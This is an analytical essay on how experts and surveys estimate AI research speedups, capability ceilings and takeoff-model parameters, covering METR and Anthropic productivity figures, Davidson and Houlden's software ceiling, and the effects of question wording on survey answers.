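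In an earlier staff survey at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, 27 per cent of the work done with Claude consisted of tasks that would not otherwise have been done. Such tasks also affect estimates that don't rely on memory. In February 2026, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with the coding agent Claude Code, and used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13. The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the true gain is substantially lower.

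METR has several doubts about its survey. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to finish a long questionnaire. The questions about months and about the fraction of value should have given equivalent answers, but they didn't. METR's own staff, who know the 2025 result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR weakly believes this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but they may also have overreacted to it, or their work may differ from that of the other groups.

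METR then examined the seven respondents who claimed a gain of tenfold or more on at least two value questions. Two had public work, and METR is confident that both overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more respondents' claims, and judged that a fifth respondent had gained speed or quantity rather than value. The other two gave too little detail to assess.

### The fading memory of working without AI

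All these questions ask people to imagine working without AI, which becomes harder as they get used to it. Developers in the 2025 trial misjudged the effect even though they still did half of their tasks without AI and so had a recent comparison. An employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, had not personally written any code for about five months. Someone in that position has to compare this week's work with a memory of different projects. For tasks that people took on only because of AI, they have no earlier work to compare with.

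The comparison also becomes ambiguous. A programmer who lost access to AI tomorrow would be out of practice and stuck with code she had never read closely, so she might be slower than she was in 2022. A takeoff model that defines its multiplier relative to a company without AI requires a comparison with people who are used to working without it. An expert who instead imagines losing the tools next week could give a much higher multiplier.

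### The fourfold gain at Anthropic

The most important self-report for takeoff models comes from people who build frontier AI. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report released with the model, Anthropic says technical staff estimated their productivity gain over "zero AI assistance" at about fourfold. The answers varied widely, and this figure is their geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme answers than an ordinary average.

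*When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. METR describes this as a Slack poll. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition and partly because METR found that developers overestimate such gains.

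Limiting answers to projects respondents would have done anyway should have removed the effect of new tasks. If respondents followed that restriction, the change in value could be even larger than fourfold. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of their current tasks instead, in which case the change in value is smaller. A reader can't tell from the answers which comparison respondents had in mind.

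Other estimates for the same company are lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the labour speedup across the company at about 1.55, with low confidence. Its author expects well-informed Anthropic employees to give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated the gain from code output. Anthropic had reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before 2025. If coding once took half of a researcher's time and the rest of the work goes no faster, a Cobb-Douglas function gives a gain of the square root of eight, or 2.83. Kwa found that this result changes very little if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other than the function assumes. It changes more if the new code is wordier or less useful than the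 old. With a rough correction for wordiness and a smaller speedup for high-stakes code, the gain falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

This method doesn't require anyone to imagine working without AI. But it assumes that researchers spend their time where it produces the most value, which again depends on how well they judge how much AI helps them. A researcher who writes code because it has become fun adds to the line count and raises the estimate.

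In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution appeared to be real, but smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. Anthropic followed up only on favourable claims, so it was bound to find more overstatement than understatement, but the results show that experienced users of 2026 tools can still overrate them.

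Even an accurate estimate of the labour speedup would not determine how much faster the company as a whole makes progress. Anthropic thinks that a fourfold gain yields a progress multiplier below 2, and that reaching 2 would take a gain roughly ten times as large. If the elasticity is constant, this implies an exponent of about 0.19 and a present multiplier of about 1.3. Redwood Research calculates that a true fourfold labour speedup would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, and that a speedup of 5.3 would be enough to double it. Any error in engineers' reported gains also carries over into the feedback-loop calculation by Cunningham and colleagues.

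Direct estimates of progress also vary widely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on employee surveys and internal data on models, computing power and staffing, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis of the benchmarks.

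### Why the 2025 error is not a correction factor

The 2025 trial gives good reason to doubt that using AI every day is enough to know how much it helps. It also weakens a common defence of survey results, that different people and different questions give similar answers. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. Developers in the trial had forecast almost the same figure for their speed that spring, but the trial measured a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so the survey respondents may have been right, but their agreement with the developers isn't evidence that they were.

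The 2025 trial isn't enough to determine how much to reduce later estimates of speedup, because two different corrections fit its result exactly. The developers believed that their speedup was 1.25 when it was 0.84, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's threefold speedup by 1.5 gives 2. The same error can also be expressed as a difference in time. The developers underestimated the time they needed with AI by 39 percentage points of the time they needed without it. A threefold speedup means needing 33 per cent of that time, and adding 39 points gives 72 per cent, or a speedup of only 1.4. It's also possible that neither correction holds for larger speedups.

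The second trial shows how quickly such a correction could go out of date. Its returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and METR thinks the real saving was probably greater. If they had still believed that AI saved them 20 per cent, they would have been about right, and correcting their estimate would have wrongly predicted a slowdown. This is only an illustration, because the interval around the 18 per cent estimate is wide, but the size of the error depends on the tools as well as on the people.

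The misperception may also depend on experience. Kwa attributes part of the 2025 misperception to inexperience with AI, which doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff. Becker and colleagues give only limited support for this, since developers who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. But few people in early 2025 had nearly as much practice as Anthropic's researchers have now. Some respondents, possibly including METR's staff, already correct their answers for this misperception, so discounting those answers would correct for it twice.

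The trial is even weaker evidence about estimates for a fully automated laboratory. The developers misjudged a small effect on tasks they had just done, perhaps because the work felt easier. Forethought's interviewees were imagining a laboratory full of digital copies, so they had no such experience to mislead them and could have erred in either direction. The trial is a reason to widen the ranges around their multipliers, but not to lower the middle of those ranges.

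A usable correction would need repeated measurements of both believed and actual speedup in the same people, using current tools. These measurements are becoming harder to get because fewer people agree to work without AI. METR wants to survey the same respondents again, and could then compare their forecast of a 2.5-fold gain in value by March 2027 with what they report at that time. This would test whether they can predict their own future answers, but not whether those answers are accurate.

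## Estimates of ceilings and returns that no one has observed

No technology improves forever, so many models of AI progress include a capability ceiling, which is the level beyond which a capability, or the efficiency of AI software, cannot rise. A distant ceiling hardly slows progress at the start, which makes it very hard to estimate from experience. Logistic growth is the simplest example. Let y be the level of a technology as a multiple of today's level, K the ceiling, and g the growth rate the technology would have if there were no ceiling:

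growth = g × y × (1 − y/K)

Dividing by y gives the growth rate, g × (1 − y/K):

| Level (y) | Growth rate if K = 100 | Growth rate if K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 0.99g | 0.999g |
| 11 | 0.89g | 0.989g |
| 50 | 0.50g | 0.95g |
| 90 | 0.10g | 0.91g |

Today the two growth rates differ by less than 1 per cent, and the gap reaches 10 per cent only when the technology is 11 times better than now. At a level of 50, one growth rate has halved while the other has barely fallen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the same equation to show how growth can look exponential for a long time while the term that will eventually stop it is still tiny.

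Measurements of AI progress are far too imprecise to detect a difference of 1 per cent. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) cites an estimate from Epoch AI that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months, against 16 months in the study Cotra used. Cotra's source held the level of performance fixed, which explains part of the difference. A researcher who has spent ten years inside a laboratory has therefore seen nothing that favours a ceiling of 100 over a ceiling of 1,000 or no ceiling. If she gives a figure for K, it has to come from an argument, such as a physical limit or a comparison with the brain.

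### A ceiling built up from the human brain

Davidson and Houlden needed a ceiling on software progress for their model of what happens after AI takes over AI research. Their simulation starts with the workforce of digital copies from the Forethought interviews, a 900-fold increase in labour. The supply of chips then stays fixed, and progress comes only from better software. They put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software that first automates research. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each order of magnitude as one year of progress at that pace.

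They reached this range in two steps, and first estimated the efficiency of human learning. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, 30 years of learning (about 10^9 seconds) take 10^24 operations. They assumed that training the first AI able to automate research would take 10^28 operations, which makes human learning 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude, more efficient. They widened this estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

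The figure of 10^15 comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* No one can measure this quantity with a brain scan, so Carlsmith consulted neuroscientists and other experts and compared several methods, such as counting the signals that pass between neurons and working out how much compute a machine needs to do the job of a small part of the nervous system. He concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. Counting signals gave him a range from 10^13 to 10^17. That range alone would put the gap between AI and human learning at two to six orders of magnitude, so Davidson and Houlden's range allows for little uncertainty in the other quantity, the amount of compute needed to train the AI.

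Carlsmith's report is a good example of how to consult experts about something no one has observed. It sets out each argument separately, and Open Philanthropy published notes on many of his conversations with experts, so a neuroscientist who rejects one assumption can see how much the estimate should change.

The estimate of how far software could go beyond the brain is weaker. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than people do, with a guess at how much each would add:

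| Improvement on human learning | Guessed gain (times) |
|---|---|
| Much more data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 |
| Data of higher quality | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

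Some of these guesses are based on calculations, though the guess about better learning algorithms has no comparable support. The estimate of the gain from more data uses a published rule for language models, which calls for about 20 units of training text for each adjustable parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, at one per second. If the rule held for brains, the right balance of parameters and data would save four to five orders of magnitude of compute, though Davidson and Houlden note that it might not hold. The estimate of the gain from relevance starts with the difference between the eight hours a day, at most, that people spend on focused learning and the 24 that an AI could spend.

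The low guesses multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to about 14. Davidson and Houlden cut 14 to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson said he had interviewed various people about possible gains beyond the brain, asked them to guess the sizes, and had others review the results. A critic asked why a better learning algorithm should add a factor of at most 30 rather than 300 or 3 million. Davidson agreed that this guess was especially ungrounded, since it covered every improvement not counted elsewhere, and that his simulation understated the uncertainty about the ceiling. He still thought the interviews provided some evidence, because they could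 have turned up no large gains beyond the brain but instead turned up several, which widened his own range.

That defence is reasonable but limited. Listing possible gains can show that a ceiling just above the brain is unlikely, but it can't show where the gains stop. The list also seems not to have determined the upper end. The total was originally 12 orders of magnitude, until another commenter multiplied the high guesses and got 14. Davidson corrected the total but kept 10 in the main results. The hundredfold correction didn't change the final figure because that figure depended on how large a total he found believable.

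Physics and past progress don't establish the ceiling either. Davidson roughly calculated from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, that computers could become about six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than the brain. But this is a limit on the energy used per operation, and the ceiling concerns how much a system can learn from a given number of operations. The training compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by about two orders of magnitude in three years, and Davidson and Houlden doubted a very high ceiling because they didn't know of a much larger gain in AI training. Davidson later accepted that this was a weaker reason than he had thought, because the figure measures how much less compute developers need to reproduce an old capability, while the ceiling concerns how much more capability they can get from the same compute.

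### How much the ceiling matters

Davidson and Houlden's model, which doesn't use the logistic equation, represents returns to research mainly with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. They estimated r mainly from past growth rates, with a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress speeds up while r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. The model lowers r by the same amount each time software doubles, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

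Progress therefore stops accelerating once software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r of the distance to the ceiling, with r at its starting value and distance measured in orders of magnitude. If r starts at 1.2, acceleration stops after 1 order of magnitude when the ceiling is 6 orders away, and after 2.7 when it is 16 away. If r starts at 3.6, the figures are 4.3 and 11.6. A higher ceiling therefore prolongs acceleration more when returns are also high.

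In this model, unlike the logistic one, a distant ceiling affects progress from the beginning. A laboratory could in principle measure how fast r falls and work out where it will reach zero. But with the median values, r falls by only about 0.1 for each order of magnitude, which is tiny compared with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The calculation would also require r to fall in a straight line. Davidson and Houlden say this assumption could easily be very wrong in either direction, because returns might collapse long before the ceiling or hold steady until just below it.

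Their simulation gives a probability of about 60 per cent that AI makes more than three years' progress in one year, and about 20 per cent that it makes more than ten. When Davidson raised the upper end of the guess about gains beyond the brain from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the probability of more than three years' progress barely changed. The probability of more than ten years' progress rose by about 10 percentage points from around 15 per cent, and the probability of more than 15 years' progress in four months rose from about zero to about 10 per cent.

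The ceiling has little effect on the forecast of a threefold acceleration, but it does affect forecasts of anything more extreme. Davidson and Houlden also conclude that progress won't be 30 times faster over a year without a major paradigm change. Their model could not have produced any other result, because it allows at most 16 years' worth of progress in total.

### Limits on research taste

Other models need a limit on a skill, such as research taste. AI Futures Project warns that data support only some of the parameter values in its December 2025 model, and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". In that model, taste rises by a roughly constant factor with each standard deviation above the median researcher, until a limit slows the increase. If someone three standard deviations above the median has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, someone nine standard deviations above it would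 have about 50 times as much at that constant factor.

The team has some evidence that the factor is constant among humans, from a survey with 12 responses. The answers imply that taste rises about as fast per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the best researcher as between the median and the best. The median ratio of the two rates is 1.01 if the best researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if she is the best of 100.

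We can't infer the limit from these answers, for the same reason that we can't infer K from today's growth rate. If taste followed the logistic equation, the gain per standard deviation at 3.7 times the median would be 0.963 times its value without a limit if the limit were 100, and 0.996 times that value if the limit were 1,000. That difference is smaller than the gap between 1.01 and 0.95, which comes only from changing the assumed number of researchers. A larger survey would improve the estimate within the human range but would still provide no information about machines far above it.

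Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* shows how far outside that range such estimates go. In a field of two million people, someone six standard deviations above the median would be the best on about 500 Earths, and someone seven above it would be the best on about 400,000. The paper's guess is that human variability ends somewhere between seven and nine standard deviations, but it also considers an AI at eleven. No expert has worked with anyone that capable, so one asked about such a system can only extend the pattern she has seen or guess where it stops holding.

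### Half the researchers, or unlimited compute

Surveys have also asked how progress responds to its inputs. These questions seem easier, because the respondents have at least worked with the inputs. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much less progress there would have been if only half as much of an input had been available over the past decade. The inputs were researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

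Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced AI progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it the least. But they saw all five factors as important and disagreed widely about each. Grace and colleagues found more answers of 0 and 100 per cent than they expected, and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question. An answer of 100 per cent for researcher effort, for example, means that halving it would have prevented all progress, which is hard to believe.

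The item on computing costs is ambiguous. Suppose the price of a computation fell from 100 to 10 over the decade (invented numbers). Half of that fall could mean a final price of 55, at which the same money would buy less than a fifth of the compute researchers actually had. It could also mean half the fall in proportional terms, to a price of about 32, at which the same money would buy just under a third. Neither is the same as having half the hardware. The inputs also overlap, since funding pays for both researchers and chips, so a modeller can't treat the answers as five separate elasticities.

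Even if the question about halving labour were clear, the answers would reveal little about a fully automated laboratory. In the CES function with equal weights and fixed compute, halving labour cuts research output by 27 per cent if p is 0.61, 29 per cent in the Cobb-Douglas case, and 33 per cent if p is −1. Nobody remembers a decade of research well enough to choose between 27 and 33 per cent. Yet a hundredfold increase in labour raises output 35-fold if p is 0.61 and only twofold if p is −1.

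Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked how much AI progress would speed up if every researcher had unlimited computational resources. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. The pace of progress would at least double, according to 51.2 per cent of participants. The question was on the same page as a chart showing that the compute used for landmark AI systems doubled every three and a half months, which may have encouraged participants to think of compute as the main driver.

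The result is compatible with very different models. With equal weights and fixed labour, unlimited compute at most doubles research output if p is −1, but raises it without limit in the Cobb-Douglas case. An answer of "100 per cent or more" is consistent with both. Unlimited compute would also allow much larger training runs, so the answers mix the value of more experiments with the value of bigger models. Some respondents were also careless with probabilities. Of the 157 that Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted as experts, 41 gave a probability of 0 or 100 per cent to at least one uncertain near-term event, such as the arrival of highly autonomous cars by a given year.

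Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest, because their respondents had not seen AI do much research. Later questions have been more specific. The AI 2027 poll about working with a tenth of the compute has the advantage that many researchers have worked with much less compute than they have now. AI 2027 used the answers to derive a speedup of 21 for the laboratory of digital copies, and Davidson and Houlden adopted that figure. Most of the uncertainty comes from extrapolating from a familiar compute shortage to that laboratory.

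Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland suggested considering the reverse case, a laboratory with a thirtieth of today's researchers, each thinking at a thirtieth of normal speed. Davidson and Houlden reason that if its progress would be much slower than today's, abundant AI labour might make progress much faster. This inference holds in a Cobb-Douglas model with equal weights, where cutting labour by a factor of 900 slows research 30-fold and raising it by the same factor speeds research up 30-fold. But if p is −1, the same cut slows research about 450-fold, while the same increase only doubles its speed. A respondent can therefore be right that the slow laboratory would get almost nothing done and still have no reason to expect a large gain from adding labour.

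Davidson and Houlden also calculated the speedup directly. They gave labour an exponent of 0.5 and applied a further exponent of 0.6 to the number of copies, because people who work in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. Thinking 30 times as fast then makes progress 5.5 times faster, and having 30 times as many copies multiplies that by 2.8, for a total speedup of 15. They know of no good evidence for the 0.6. With 0.3 the total would be 9, and with 1 it would be 30. They chose a median of 8, below both the 15 and the three figures they had derived from surveys (10, 21 and 28), partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

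A pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, to forecast how AI progress would respond to AI labour. They were to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027, and estimate the probability that the rate of AI progress would then more than triple. This probability gives a modeller less information than a full curve of how progress responds to labour, but people can check the forecast if AI reaches that level by 2027.

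### What climate scientists have that AI researchers lack

Some parameters rest on opinion only because nobody has run the experiment. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, includes a parameter for how quickly trained people can tell real text from text written by a model. Epoch AI used an internal poll to help set this parameter, with a median of 53.1 and a 15th to 85th percentile range of 9.84 to 290, and called it perhaps the most subjective in the model. A study with trained judges could narrow that thirtyfold range, but no study today can do the same for a software ceiling, which is more usefully compared with other quantities that no experiment can measure.

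No one has observed climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, because the full response takes centuries. Morgan and Keith interviewed 16 American climate scientists for *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995) and found less disagreement about climate sensitivity than about many other aspects of the climate. Zickfeld and colleagues (2010) interviewed 14 leading climate scientists, ten of whom gave a probability of more than 17 per cent to a sensitivity above 4.5°C. These experts were uncertain, and some may have been wrong, but they had relevant evidence about the parameter.

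Climate scientists could estimate climate sensitivity from the warming since the nineteenth century, from the temperatures of ice ages and warm periods in the distant past, and from the physics of radiation, water vapour and clouds. Each approach has a different weakness. For example, air pollution has masked some of the recent warming, and evidence about ice ages depends on reconstructed temperatures. Because the errors have different causes, agreement between the approaches is some evidence that the estimate is right.

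Estimates of AI parameters are much less independent. The Forethought interviews supplied two of Davidson and Houlden's estimates of the initial speedup and one of the two calculations behind AI 2027's multiplier of 25. Davidson and Houlden estimate the ceiling from a single chain of guesses, with no second method to check it against.

Climate scientists also extrapolate less far beyond past conditions. Atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen by about half since before industrialisation, and at times in the distant past it was more than double its pre-industrial level. Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins with a 900-fold increase in research labour and continues as software improves by many orders of magnitude, and no earlier period of research resembles that.

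Well-tested physics also limits how the climate can respond to more carbon dioxide. AI research has no comparable theory, so modellers have to choose the form of the equation as well as its parameters. Ord shows how much can depend on this choice. If the rate of progress is proportional to A × log(A), where A is AI capability, capability grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. If the logarithm is raised to a power even slightly above one, capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Nobody expects that to happen, but the example shows that two almost identical equations can describe different kinds of growth.

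The quantity being estimated is also less clear than a degree of warming, which means the same thing to all climate scientists. Davidson and Houlden's "software" combines the number of AI copies, their speed and their ability, and the model converts speed and ability into an equivalent number of copies. Two experts could agree on every fact about a future AI system and still disagree about how many times its software had doubled.

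When experts estimate the gap between AI and human learning, their conditions come closest to those of climate scientists. Neuroscientists can study brains in several ways, and companies know how much compute they use for training, so experts can argue about that part of the ceiling with evidence that may improve. For the part above human learning, they have no working example of a better general learner.

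## How the wording of a question changes the answer

An expert who has never seen a fully automated laboratory has to imagine one from the question, so small changes in wording can lead to very different answers. There is little direct evidence on how wording affects estimates of research multipliers. The best experiments are about car journeys and factories, and the best survey comparisons are about when advanced AI will arrive. Only some of their lessons apply to multipliers.

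### Time saved or times faster

People can describe the same speedup as a multiplier or as a share of time saved. If AI removes a fraction s of the time a task takes, the work goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. For a task that used to take an hour:

| Times as fast | Time needed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.32 | 46 minutes | 24% |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 50% |
| 3 | 20 minutes | 67% |
| 6 | 10 minutes | 83% |
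| 10 | 6 minutes | 90% |
| 20 | 3 minutes | 95% |

Going from normal speed to twice normal speed saves 30 minutes, but going from three times to six times saves only 10. Near the bottom of the table, an extra five percentage points of time saved doubles the multiplier.

The psychologist Ola Svenson found that people are bad at converting between speed and time. *The time-saving bias* describes a 1970 experiment in which participants judged how much time a traveller saves over a fixed distance by going faster. For a trip of 13 kilometres, they underestimated the saving when the original speed was low and overestimated it when the original speed was high. Their answers rose with the increase in speed divided by the higher speed, whereas a correct calculation also divides by the original speed. By the participants' rule, doubling the speed would save the same amount of time whatever the original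 speed.

When people choose between two improvements, they use an even simpler rule and pick the one with the larger ratio of new speed to old. *Decisions among time saving options* (Svenson, 2008) found that this rule predicted wrong choices about road travel, and *Biased decisions concerning productivity increase options* (Svenson, 2011) found the same bias in choices about factories. According to *Pace yourself*, a paper on ways to improve such judgements, Svenson's participants preferred raising output from 50 to 120 units an hour over raising it from 30 to 60. Going from 30 to 60 saves more time, because it cuts the time per unit from 2 minutes to 1, while going from 50 to 120 cuts it from 1.2 minutes to 0.5.

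Svenson, Gonzalez and Eriksson (2014), in *Modeling and debiasing resource saving judgments*, gave participants a task from which they could learn that raising productivity from 20 to 40 items per man-month saves more labour than raising it from 40 to 60. For 120 items, the first change saves three man-months and the second saves one. After this practice, their judgements improved, but some of the bias remained.

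These experiments apply to research multipliers only when a respondent has to convert between speed and time. Someone who already thinks in multipliers doesn't have to, but researchers remember projects in weeks, and AI helps with some tasks much more than others. Suppose AI makes a researcher nine times as fast at tasks that used to take half of her time and doesn't affect the rest. The average of the two speedups, nine and one, is five, but work that used to take 100 hours now takes 55.6, a speedup of only 1.8. A respondent who averages speeds will overestimate her labour speedup, and the error grows as the gains become more uneven. Forethought's interviewer avoided one conversion by asking for times and dividing afterwards.

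The time-saving bias may also partly explain why the answers to METR's questions about months didn't match the answers to its questions about the fraction of value, though METR didn't design its survey to isolate the bias.

The scale also matters when a modeller combines answers. If one expert gives a multiplier of 2 and another gives 20, the average multiplier is 11. If they instead say how long a year's progress would take, their answers are 6 months and 0.6 months. The average is then 3.3 months, which implies a multiplier of 3.6. The geometric mean gives a multiplier of 6.3 on either scale, so it is a safer choice when the modeller has to reduce the answers to one number.

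### The company used for comparison

A multiplier has no meaning without a baseline, and surveys have used different baselines, from a company with no AI to one that lacks only recent models.

The choice of baseline, today's progress or progress without AI, makes little difference while AI adds little to progress, but it matters more every year. Suppose a researcher always expects a fully automated laboratory to progress 10 times as fast as one without AI. If today's tools multiply progress by 1.2, she should say that the automated laboratory would be 8.3 times as fast as today's. Once the tools double progress, she should say 5 times. Her answer to the same question about "today" would fall by 40 per cent although her view hasn't changed.

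METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. That comparison with the company's own past includes changes in staff and computing power, so it is not a research speedup multiplier, which compares progress with and without AI's help. METR tentatively judged that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that is right and the other 20 per cent would have happened anyway, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI, and the multiplier would be 2/1.2, or about 1.7. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

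### Every task or every occupation

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers two very similar questions. In one, respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers; in the other, they estimate when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. Both definitions cover what is feasible rather than what companies will adopt, and exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service.

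The dates respondents give for machines doing every task and for machines doing every job have never been close, even though machines that can do every task can presumably do every job made up of those tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the gap in the first survey, and the gap persists in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. The table gives the year by which respondents as a group put the chance at 50 per cent. The first three rows are from Grace and colleagues and the last is from Portfolio.

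| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, and because the two versions of the question differ in several ways, we can't tell from the results which difference matters. Only the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the version about occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest cases may have led them to give later dates. Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work only when they thought about occupations, or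 may have estimated adoption despite the instructions. Physical work is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because computer and mathematical jobs were the most common suggestions for the last occupations.

A question about what happens when "AI automates AI research" has the same ambiguity. One respondent may picture AI doing the tasks that researchers now write down in their plans, while another may picture it replacing researchers entirely, including their judgement about what to try next. The two could give very different multipliers even if they agreed about what would happen in each case. We can't apply the gap of 56 or 69 years to these answers, because a multiplier has no date.

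Respondents can also be forecasting other people's answers rather than the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts called LEAP and sometimes asks them to predict what the panel will say in future. On one such question, the average expert thought that 23 per cent of panelists would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as an ordinary probability, then restored the original wording, according to a later note to *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who is sure that AI will progress slowly could still expect 23 per cent of her colleagues to disagree. Similarly, an expert asked what multiplier most researchers would give is predicting their answers, which may differ from her own estimate.

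### A year or a probability

AI Impacts also randomly gave respondents one of two answer formats. Half received three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and supplied the number of years until each milestone would be that likely. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. In 2023, respondents who supplied years put a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away, compared with 34 years among those who supplied probabilities. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The two surveys can still be compared because both used both formats, but the date itself depends heavily on the mix of formats. Grace and colleagues weighted the formats equally because they don't know which is more accurate.

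Some of the gap could come from how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that analysts must use judgement both when they fit a distribution to each response and when they combine the distributions into one curve. For example, if a respondent gives probabilities of 5, 10 and 30 per cent for within 10, 20 and 50 years, her 50 per cent date comes entirely from the shape of the fitted curve, because she never stated one.

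Surveyors face the same choice when asking about parameters. They can ask for the median multiplier or for the probability that the multiplier exceeds 3, as METR and the Forecasting Research Institute did in their pilot study. The AI Impacts result is a good reason not to treat the two kinds of answer as interchangeable, but it doesn't show whether either format gives higher multipliers. Finding that out would take a randomised test on multipliers.

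Not every change of wording has a large effect. When Grace and colleagues added an example about bias to their definition of AI safety research, respondents' views on how much society should prioritise it did not change significantly. But respondents chose from five verbal answers, and most probably had an opinion already. Wording is likely to have more influence on an expert who has to invent a multiplier on the spot.

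### Fewer and slower researchers

A surveyor can also reverse the multiplier question by asking about Greenblatt and Lifland's slow company, which has today's chips but only 1/900 of today's research labour.

Most people would expect an AI company's progress to fall a great deal if it had much less labour. The argument is that companies' current amount of labour is not special. If research would almost stop with much less labour, someone who expects little benefit from much more has to explain why the benefit runs out at about today's level.

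As the earlier comparison of two values of p showed, agreeing about the slow company doesn't commit anyone to a large speedup. The same calculation for four values gives:

| p | Slowdown with 1/900 of the labour | Speedup with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 3 times | about 300 times |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 30 times | 30 times |
| −0.5 | 240 times | 3.7 times |
| −1 | 450 times | 2 times |

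In every row, the two numbers multiply to about 900. So within this family of models, the worse the slow company would do, the less a company with abundant labour would gain. The reason is that a company with 1/900 of the labour and all of the chips is like a copy of today's laboratory at 1/900 of its size that has received 900 times its share of chips. If extra chips help a small team very little, the slow company crawls. The respondent's answer therefore mostly concerns the value of abundant compute, and it tells us about abundant labour only if the two inputs play similar roles. (This also assumes that a laboratory at 1/900 of the size would make 1/900 of the progress, which is doubtful for research.)

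The main explanation for why the benefit should run out near today's level is that companies choose that level. A sensible company divides its budget so that another dollar spent on salaries brings no more progress than another dollar spent on compute. At that mix both inputs are scarce, so losing most of either would be crippling, and adding only one would soon bring diminishing returns. This argument works better for the number of researchers than for their speed. No company has been able to hire staff who think 30 times as fast, so current budgets aren't evidence that faster thought would add little.

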